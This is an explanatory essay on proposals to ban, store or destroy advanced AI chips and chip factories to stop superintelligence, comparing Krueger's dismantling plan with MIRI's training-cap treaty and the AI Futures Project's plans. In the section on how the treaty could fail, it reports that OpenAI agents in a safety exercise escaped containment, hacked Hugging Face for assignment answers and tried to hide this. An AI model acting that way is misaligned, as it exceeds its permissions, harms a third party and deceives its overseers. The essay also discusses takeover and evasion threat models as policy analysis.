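# Destroying or Banning Advanced Computing Hardware to Stop AI: Feasibility and Ethics

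## What the proposal is and what hardware it targets

Proposals to destroy or ban advanced computing hardware aim to stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by removing the machines it runs on: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the factories that make them. Their proponents fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, could kill humanity or take control from it. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that getting rid of the chips and the factories would halt AI progress. (Compute means computing power.) *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a reason for such a broad measure. Nobody knows at what level of ability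 AI becomes dangerous, so preventing superintelligence in practice means stopping all AI research and development for decades.

### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip does an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time, whereas a laptop's main processor handles a modest number of varied tasks very quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, explains that most of the calculation in AI can be done in parallel. For that kind of work, *If Anyone Builds It* puts the advantage of AI chips over standard computer processors at tens to thousands of times.

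The best-known example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. It cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and needs the cooling of a data centre. Phones are far less powerful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on an iPhone 12 would take more than 60,000 years. Wiring hundreds of small chips together does not solve the problem, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, because delays in passing data between them and their limited memory make each one far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

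So a ban could in principle spare phones and laptops, but it would need a numerical threshold for the chips it covers. AI 2027 sets one for its forecast using "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores about 15,800. The forecast counts any chip that scores at least 4,000, just below Nvidia's best chip of 2021, and also has enough of that performance per unit of area. If a legal ban used a similar threshold, manufacturers could keep selling chips that fell slightly below it. The ban would also affect a few uses unrelated to AI, since physicists and weather forecasters run simulations on the same chips.

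AI developers use the chips for training, which builds a model through one very large calculation, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which trained Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The amount of computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

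Rough arithmetic shows why this takes a building full of chips. An H100 performs at most about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a format the major labs now use widely. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand chips would need a month, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Inference takes far less hardware per copy of a model than training does, but serving a great many users takes many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. The same chips can do both jobs, so stopping training while keeping chatbots requires monitoring how the chips are used. Removing the chips avoids the need for monitoring but also takes away the chatbots.

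### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them in fabs (chip factories) located mostly in Taiwan. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuit patterns onto silicon, with features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, using optics from the German firm Zeiss. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

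The processor needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory. This memory is the most expensive component of the finished chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of it. They ship it to TSMC, which joins it with the processor in a single package. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

After final assembly on a board, the chip goes into a server, the server into a rack, and the rack into a very large data centre with its own cooling and heavy power lines. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, will need $32 billion, more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

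Shutting down ASML or TSMC would therefore stop most, but not all, of the world's supply of new AI chips. US export controls cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei now has its chips made through a separate supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Krueger estimates that Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and that SMIC, China's best manufacturer, is further behind. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that rebuilding the whole supply chain from scratch would take even an advanced country more than a decade.

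Closing these firms would also affect products that have little to do with AI. TSMC makes smartphone chips, and the three memory companies supply makers of cars and games consoles. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI because phones and laptops have not improved much lately, but he is vague about which production lines would stay open. If Anyone Builds It more definitely proposes letting the fabs keep making ordinary chips, under monitoring that confirms they make nothing else.

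### Why hardware and not data, methods or people

The standard argument for acting on hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and compute, with skilled people needed for all three. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why that makes them easier to control:

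- They are detectable. Large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity.
- They are excludable. A government can keep a chip out of somebody's hands, which is much harder to do with a file or an idea.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can count chips and work out what they are capable of.
- Their supply chain is concentrated. A few firms dominate design, lithography and fabrication.

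Hardware has also driven much of the growth in AI. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 27% from using better ones, and the rest from longer training runs.

This paper's nineteen contributors, among them OpenAI staff and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want governments to monitor, steer and restrain AI through its chips. They list a dozen possible mechanisms, such as an international chip registry and physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, and none involves destroying anything. They would exempt small-scale computing. They also warn that better algorithms and better chips erode such controls, and that some dangerous specialised models may need little compute.

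People who want to dismantle the hardware have adopted the four properties for a harsher purpose, but not all four suit it equally well. Detectability and a concentrated supply chain matter a great deal for eliminating chips, while exact measurement matters more for setting a limit and leaving the chips running. The contrast with data and algorithms both helps and hurts their case. Chips can be destroyed, but the published research and copied models would survive and could be used on any hardware built later. The proposal therefore has to cover the factories as well as the chips.

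### From a building moratorium to air strikes

The mildest measure is a moratorium on building new data centres, which the American senator Bernie Sanders has called for. Krueger says his own plan goes further than Sanders's. A moratorium would leave every existing chip running, and owners could still put newer chips into old buildings or build in another country.

A ban on making AI chips would act one step further up the supply chain. *If Anyone Builds It* calls such a ban simple because there are few suppliers to watch, though it describes its overall plan as a first draft and asks for criticism. Existing chips would remain and would lose their value slowly. Epoch AI found that developers were still training leading models on a typical top chip 3.9 years after its release. That figure comes from a market in which better chips kept arriving. Under a ban, with no better chips to buy, owners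 would presumably run the old ones until they broke.

Under monitored storage, governments would register the chips, keep them in known places and send in inspectors. *If Anyone Builds It* would let some of the chips keep running existing models such as ChatGPT, but it concedes that preventing new research on them would be a challenge. Inspectors would have to work on site, because remote checks would probably require new chips designed for that purpose. A stricter version would keep the chips switched off and under guard.

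Krueger proposes destroying the chips by international agreement. The United States and China would commit first, with ways to check on each other, and he thinks that might be enough to persuade other countries to join. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case some started again in secret. The practical difference from storage is that if the agreement failed, owners could switch stored chips back on almost at once, whereas replacing destroyed ones would take a working fab.

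Destruction by force is the most extreme option. Krueger recalls that Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb one another to stop superintelligence, and that most people then thought this a fringe view. A few years later the researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of Meta's superintelligence work, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states might go to war over superintelligence. The bombing of data centres is one of the outcomes Krueger wants to prevent. He fears that governments that ignore the danger until a disaster happens will then choose whatever response is quickest.

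Who could act depends on the measure. The United States could act alone, through ordinary law, against most of the installed chips, because they are on its territory. It could not close TSMC's Taiwanese fabs or ASML that way, so a worldwide production ban would need at least a small group of states, and a lasting agreement would need China. Any state able to strike another could use force. Private individuals have no legal power over the hardware. They could only use persuasion or sabotage, as the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, did when they broke machines. Krueger and *If Anyone Builds It* both address their plans to governments.

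### How much hardware there is

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Because a new chip can do the work of several old ones, analysts usually count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations, so a Google chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3. By that measure, the total sold was also about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. These are estimates from company accounts and press reports, and for most of the underlying ranges the high end is about twice the low end.

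Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated in the United States. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

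OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing hardware they use. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI add up to around 6 million H100-equivalents in use in December 2025, well under half of the total running at the time. An order to dismantle the hardware would therefore fall mainly on cloud companies, and an order covering only the chips these five developers use would leave most chips in place.

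The largest site in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s and a capacity of 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of that capacity. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues (2025) put the leading systems at more than 100,000 chips each in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's catalogue now covers 99 sites, which can draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The catalogue is far from complete, and the 86 sites it held in September accounted for an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

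All of these totals go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to figures Epoch AI published in November 2026. If that pace has held, capacity will have grown from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips and shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter alone, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have had in total nine months earlier.

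## The case for dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them

Krueger has made the fullest public case for getting rid of AI hardware. He teaches at the University of Montreal and was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023. That year he also initiated a statement by AI experts that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which he thought possible if governments controlled or eliminated the chips. His later essay on dismantling the supply chain, published in April, explained how governments might do this.

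### Earlier proposals

Between 2009 and 2012, before today's AI existed, the writer Berglas proposed holding AI back by making it illegal to build faster computer chips. Berglas reasoned that a small team of programmers anywhere might take the last step to AI, whereas developing a new chip requires huge investment and many kinds of specialist. Berglas later dropped the proposal, concluding that restricting hardware would not work.

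Gwern Branwen independently made a similar but more detailed proposal in *Slowing Moore's Law*, named for the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper mainly discusses brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains and would need enormous computing power. An AI designed from scratch might need much less. Slower chips would therefore delay emulations more than designed AI, and could change which came first.

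Branwen examined whether this was feasible but declined to argue that anyone should do it, and warned that slower economic growth kills people. Branwen noted that fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and saw nuclear weapons as an encouraging precedent, since only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima, although experts had once expected them to spread everywhere. Branwen doubted that China would join, because its government depends on economic growth and regards international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it. The essay dates from October 2013 or earlier. That month, a reader on Hacker News complained that Branwen had built some 8,000 words on one unsupported sentence about the danger of emulations.

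A later forum post, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, probably from 2023, narrowed the target to faster SIMD processors, which apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, as AI chips do. (The Overton window is the range of policies that people treat as fit for discussion.) The post compares these chips to enriched uranium. A bright school student can understand the physics of a simple atomic bomb, and research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Making the uranium and plutonium was the hard part, so governments control those materials. Likewise, persuading 99% of AI researchers to behave would leave 1% who might not, while chipmaking depends on a long chain of firms, and regulators can block it at any of them.

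The post claims there would be little harm to other industries because, apart from AI, these chips are mostly used for video games and cryptocurrency mining. That is too optimistic as worded, because ordinary laptop and phone processors also contain SIMD circuits.

These proposals would all have frozen chips at their current level and left existing machines alone. That was reasonable as long as existing machines seemed too weak to be dangerous. Krueger fears that someone could build a dangerous AI with already installed hardware, so he wants that hardware removed.

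### Krueger's argument

Until 2023 Krueger saw only two options, the same two he found in a recent documentary, *The AI Doc*. Governments could watch everyone closely enough to stop misuse of AI, or they could let AI spread and risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. He changed his mind when he saw how far AI progress depended on spending vast sums on hardware. Put together from several of his essays, the argument runs like this:

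1. Superintelligence might kill everyone, and nobody has a dependable plan for controlling it.
2. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it is dangerous, so waiting for a clear warning is a gamble.
3. AI progress depends on large amounts of specialised hardware from a few suppliers.
4. If the hardware keeps spreading, dangerous AI will get cheaper to build. Governments will either drift into mass surveillance or, after a sudden disaster, bomb data centres and perhaps start a world war.
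5. Governments can remove the hardware without mass surveillance and at a bearable cost.
6. Every year of delay makes removal harder and less complete.

So governments should agree to dismantle the hardware, and soon.

For the first premise, *Stop AI* divides plans into those for staying in control of ever more powerful AI and those for stopping it from getting that powerful. Krueger thinks some plans for staying in control might work, but that nobody can count on them. A commenter replied that he had left out a third kind of plan, building an AI that looks after humanity without humans staying in charge. That would require even more confidence in the AI's values, so it is unlikely to reassure anyone who accepts the first premise.

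*Stop AI Now* defends the second premise with a comparison to chess. A weak player facing a much better one can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Similarly, tests for known dangers such as bioweapons can miss dangers nobody has foreseen. Krueger adds that progress could be sudden, for instance if researchers found a much better learning algorithm. That possibility is in tension with his third premise, because the more a new algorithm could achieve with a modest number of chips, the more hardware governments would have to remove and the less they could safely miss.

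The fourth premise is the most open to dispute because it leaves out inspection. Governments could keep the chips, register them and check what they are running, which is neither mass surveillance nor bombing. In a March article, Krueger himself wrote of controlling *or* eliminating chips. To justify dismantling them, he needs to show that control would fail or turn into something worse. His reason is that as AI gets cheaper to build, inspectors have to look at smaller and smaller collections of hardware, but he does not say how fast that would happen.

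The sixth premise has held up well so far. Chipmakers have kept adding to the world's computing capacity since Krueger's essay appeared in April. Models that anyone can download are improving too, so any hardware a round-up missed would be more useful to its owner. But the premise also implies that dismantling will eventually be too late to work, and Krueger does not say when.

*AI is not inevitable* (2025) rests its whole case on uncertainty. It does not claim that humans will certainly lose control of superhuman AI, only that the risk is not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. It also concedes that dismantling may not be the best plan, though the author has not heard a better one. The argument therefore depends on how dismantling compares with the alternatives, and a critic who fully accepts the danger could still defeat it with a less burdensome plan that gives similar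 safety.

### The plan step by step

The first step is for the American government to decide to stop AI and negotiate with China and perhaps a few other important countries. Once they agree, the rest of the world joins. Krueger expects this to take a long time. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is well ahead in both AI and chips and is racing hard.

Governments would then close the factories that make advanced chips and much of the industry that supplies them. Krueger points out that the most important companies, including TSMC, ASML and Zeiss, are in the United States or in places friendly to it. He also says that mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most high-quality silicon, though they actually produce the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. If closing the leading firms left too much capacity elsewhere, governments would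 also have to close factories that make older generations of chips, which he concedes gets harder the further back they go.

Krueger does not estimate the total cost of buying out companies and paying for stray chips, but it would be enormous, given what a single large data centre costs. A generous price for stray chips would encourage people to hand them in, but it would also encourage people to make more while any factory was still running, so it would matter whether the factories closed before the payments began.

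Countries would need ways to check on one another, and Krueger leaves the method open. He relies on data centres being hard to hide.

Krueger thinks the last step, watching former industry workers, would be nothing like mass surveillance. The list of names could still be long, because the semiconductor supply chain needs hundreds of thousands of people, according to the forum post on SIMD chips. But Krueger also says that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, only the company as a team, and that this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to copy it. If so, governments could look for groups of specialists gathering again and leave most individuals alone.

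Krueger calls the barriers to this "political, not technical", and he too uses nuclear weapons as a precedent. Those weapons have spread slowly, and he thinks governments could do better with superintelligence because nobody has it yet. He asks how the United States would have reacted if North Korea had been trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon. The precedent supports international control of a dangerous technology more than it supports dismantling. Under the nuclear treaties, many countries kept their reactors and some kept enrichment plants, under inspection, so the equivalent for AI would be to let countries keep their chips and monitor them.

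### What consumers would lose

Krueger is partly right that consumers would lose little besides AI if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone. People had good smartphones in 2016, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV machines only around 2019. AI companies also compete with consumers for parts. *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a reading list on Branwen's website, includes Micron's 2025 announcement that it was leaving the consumer memory business to concentrate on AI. Without AI buyers, memory for home computers might well get cheaper.

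But the claim assumes that manufacturers keep making the consumer products, often in the same factories. If TSMC closed completely, people would struggle to replace their phones until other manufacturers expanded. Closing the quartz mines would affect nearly everything with a chip in it. One commenter on *Stop AI* thought the plan amounted to giving up on computers, and worried that the damage would leave society unable to make any technological progress.

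Governments could protect consumers by closing only the production lines for AI chips, but this would make the plan easier to reverse. TSMC would keep its best machines and expert teams, and could return to making AI chips fairly quickly if the agreement failed. A reasonable compromise would be to scrap the EUV machines and let fabs make phone and laptop chips with older equipment. Consumers would get slower devices with shorter battery life, which most of them could accept. They would also lose AI itself, and Krueger's phrase "just AI" understates that loss.

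### How dismantling differs from a pause

Krueger defines stopping AI as an indefinite global pause, so stopping and pausing overlap. He says most people who talk about a pause imagine something milder, in which the leading companies halt their big training runs and send their researchers on holiday. The United States could do that alone and fairly fast, and China would not overtake it immediately. How long the American lead lasted would depend on how far behind China was, how hard it was racing and how much it relied on copying American companies.

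His objection is that such a pause ends after a few months, or a few years with luck. Nobody can promise to make AI safe by then, and the companies would still have all their chips. Dismantling has no end date, and a government that changed its mind would have to rebuild an industry before it could resume AI development.

Other campaigners want to use the same bottlenecks in the supply chain without destroying anything. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's machines have remote kill switches and concludes that part of a pause button already exists. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group add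 in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that owners would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. Most of today's AI hardware would eventually be retired, as Krueger wants, but people would keep their chatbots and the factories would stay open.

Legislators have proposed narrower measures. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes two bills that would ban superintelligence, one that Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament on 8 September 2026 and one that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in the United States. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has circulated a draft in Congress that expressly allows other AI development to continue.

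### Plan S and the argument from irreversibility

Krueger says little about what would happen if an agreement to stop AI broke down. Readers of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, discussed that at length. In it, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recommend a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. They work with the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026) they believe people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

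*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the four principles of Plan A, their preferred course. Governments would forbid a runaway acceleration in which AI automates AI research. Developers would publish what they do in their leading training centres. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of AI ability. If the deal collapsed, the rivals would destroy the computing hardware added since the deal began.

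The scenario also sketches a shutdown plan called Plan S. *AI 2040 Plan S*, an AI-generated podcast that may get details wrong, describes the terms. Governments prohibit new training and research into better algorithms but leave the hardware in place, so existing data centres keep running existing models. American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's projects and track every advanced chip.

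Daniel Kokotajlo's group, which wrote the scenario, prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown deal to break down eventually, plausibly within a decade according to the podcast. The race would then resume, perhaps from no better a position. Under Plan A, researchers would spend the intervening years working with AI of roughly human ability and learning to make it safe. The group also wants the benefits of AI. Kokotajlo told Semafor that they were "not exactly de-growthers". But their preference is mild, and one of them wrote in the online discussion that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better.

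In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter suggested a way to address the risk of the deal breaking down. As part of the deal, governments would destroy much of the world's AI chips, the fabs, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the companies' teams so that their shared know-how disappeared. The commenter guessed that if the deal then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years, even at full speed, to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again. Diplomats could use that time to revive the agreement.

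The best argument for destroying hardware that governments could instead lock up is that the delay would outlast the agreement. If factories were destroyed and their teams scattered, the delay would continue until they were rebuilt, so even a fairly short agreement could lead to a long delay. The commenter also thought governments would be better at controlling physical objects than ideas. Under Plan A, regulators would have to hold back better algorithms. The commenter pictured a small, overworked agency trying to work out whether an Indian company's vague paper concealed a breakthrough while other companies were already copying it, and thought such rules might slow progress by a factor of two at most.

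One of the scenario's authors called the idea a variant of Plan S and plausibly as good as Plan A, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. That many hidden chips might give a great advantage in a world without AI hardware, though not in Plan A's world of huge data centres. They could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in a month or two. The author imagined such a project in 2040, with algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient as in 2030, only a few years from automating AI research while the official negotiations dragged on.

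The commenter replied that countries that had just blown up their own EUV machines would be too afraid of AI to attempt a covert project. The commenter put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, and thought other countries would then probably bomb it. The commenter also expected most of the chips to fail after about five years, with no replacements on sale. Finally, a secret superintelligence would not have the robot factories and large data centres to take over that it would have under Plan A.

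The 70% is a guess, and two of these answers create problems for the proposal. If the threat of bombing deters cheats, dismantling would not remove the danger Krueger wanted it to remove, because bombing would remain an option for an emergency, though one that might never come. And if chips wear out in five years, closing the factories would get rid of nearly all of them anyway. Destroying the chips as well would matter mostly in those first years, when owners could otherwise switch them back on if the deal collapsed.

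Another participant objected that fear would not keep the two powers honest, because each could still gain an advantage from an AI somewhat more powerful than the deal allowed. If both believed AI to be very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit but would still be tempted to exceed it. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. That is true, but it is a different defence from the first one, and it also applies to Plan A.

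The commenter first estimated that the financial loss from dismantling would be at most twice the loss from Plan A, since stock markets would crash either way. A critic replied that giving up explosive growth for a hundred years is far more than twice as bad as giving it up for ten, and that Plan A allows a good deal of growth in the meantime. The commenter accepted this and revised the estimate, saying the initial crash under Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as under full dismantling.

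Whether destroying the hardware is worth it depends on what the world would do with the extra time. The commenter expects a long pause to help by default, and hopes that the great powers of 2126 will get on as well as France and Germany do now. Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926, but that century included the Second World War. Others wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, through genetic engineering for example, so that wiser people could decide about AI. One of the scenario's authors doubted that smarter people would be more cautious, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence are very clever. The author also thought that a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years. That is two to four times the delay that destruction is supposed to guarantee, so governments would still have to keep renewing their agreement.

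## The case for limiting hardware without destroying it

Many people who share Krueger's fear of superintelligence would still keep the chips. They find existing AI useful and think the danger lies in the next, more powerful systems. Some would limit the size of training runs, others would change what kind of chip factories make, and several legislators want to stop data centre construction or outlaw superintelligence.

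### A treaty that caps training

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI. The AI Futures Project now treats this treaty as its Plan S. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends that the American government try to negotiate either Plan S or Plan A.

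The treaty sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, though officials may make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.
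- For further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit on training computation is low. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the limit, and even that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, was three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation and leave a wide margin. They note that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Because that treaty required destroying ships, it is a better precedent for Krueger's plan than for theirs.

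Governments would enforce the limits by controlling where the chips are. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, to a declared and monitored site. Chips count as a group if they share a location, have a fast connection to each other or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

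The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner who kept to the chip limit could therefore do an illegal training run only by running the chips for years or by secretly linking several groups of chips.

Each country would keep a register of its larger groups of chips, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, presumably to stop anyone from writing chips off and keeping them. Manufacturers could keep making AI chips while inspectors tracked where the chips went. Gathering chips at known sites would also make it easier for other countries to disable them if a government broke the treaty.

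### Eight chips or sixteen

On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a tighter limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person, the number in one standard Nvidia server. They admit that a limit set too low would keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects. But they think a limit set too high would lead to everyone's death, so they don't consider it worth trying to work out exactly how big a data centre can safely be. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so most hobbyists would never notice the rule.

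This is a good argument for a low limit, but it does little to justify any particular number. By the same reasoning, a limit of four chips would be better than eight, and one better than four. The natural place to stop lowering the limit is where it would start to affect equipment that ordinary people own, and eight H100s is still far above that point.

The difference between a limit of eight and a limit of sixteen matters less than it seems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would take about eight months for better algorithms to cancel out the effect of halving the limit.

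### Why the treaty restricts research

If the threefold trend continued, the largest safe group of unmonitored chips would shrink to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 H100s in November 2025 would need to fall to about five by now and below one by the end of 2028. Regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

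A single discovery could also erase years of the safety margin that hardware limits provide. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the limits would hardly help.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in this one. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a research ban, because even if nobody could build new language models, people could learn enough from studying existing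 ones to invent more efficient methods.

In this respect the treaty is more intrusive than dismantling. Krueger would have governments monitor people who used to make chips, but a researcher with a new algorithm poses little threat without hardware to run it on. If a treaty leaves millions of chips in place, that researcher could be a threat, so governments also have to judge which research is dangerous. That is harder than identifying a chip factory to close.

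### How the treaty would start, and how it could fail

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign this treaty, and they propose building up to it in stages. Countries would begin with measures to build trust and make their AI projects more transparent, then add restrictions as political support grew. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly proposes that governments first make sure they could restrain AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. A register of chips would help with that, and it would be just as useful to a government that later chose to dismantle them. But a slow start would also give companies time to install more chips and give somebody more time to train a dangerous model.

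Scher and colleagues acknowledge an argument for dismantling the chips, which is that a country that abandoned the treaty would still have them and might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. They accept the extra risk because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI and because a milder treaty is easier to win support for. They are optimistic that good inspections and a willingness to act on the findings would be enough.

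That gets harder the longer the treaty lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which mainly analyses Plan A, shows that if the stock of computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. The same applies here, because factories would still be making AI chips. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that left after three years would have about 18 times as much computing power as when it signed. Growth would probably slow once nobody could use new chips for large training runs, but demand from users of existing models would sustain some of it. A cap on production would be a fairly simple fix.

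A harder problem is that the treaty assumes existing models are safe to run. It focuses almost entirely on training, and Scher and colleagues warn that if someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophe, governments would need much more invasive controls on inference. According to *The Closing Window*, they would then have to move even small groups of chips to monitored sites. The 16-chip limit would be far too high in that case, since 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 8 bits each.

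*we need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for stopping the hardware because nobody can recall a model once its parameters have leaked or its developer has released them, and people can then strip out its safety training. The post cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that no AI company was close to being secure against the most capable states.

In their 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new developments could weaken it, as at least two have since. In a safety exercise in 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. This is far less serious than killing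 everyone, but it makes existing models harder to treat as harmless tools.

The other development is that models now get more out of inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can match leading models if it makes many attempts at a question, reasons at length or works as an agent with suitable software. None of this requires further training. A limit on training would therefore slow the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it, at least while people had plenty of chips for running models.

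The treaty also has an influential opponent in Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland replied the next day that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably required an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause its own AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so negotiators would have to work quickly.

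### Chips that can run a model but not train one

The "hardwired pause" that the Berkeley-led group proposed in October 2026 would build the restriction into the chip. Training repeatedly changes a model's parameters, while inference only reads them. A chip that can only read parameters can run an existing model to answer questions but is of little use for building a new one.

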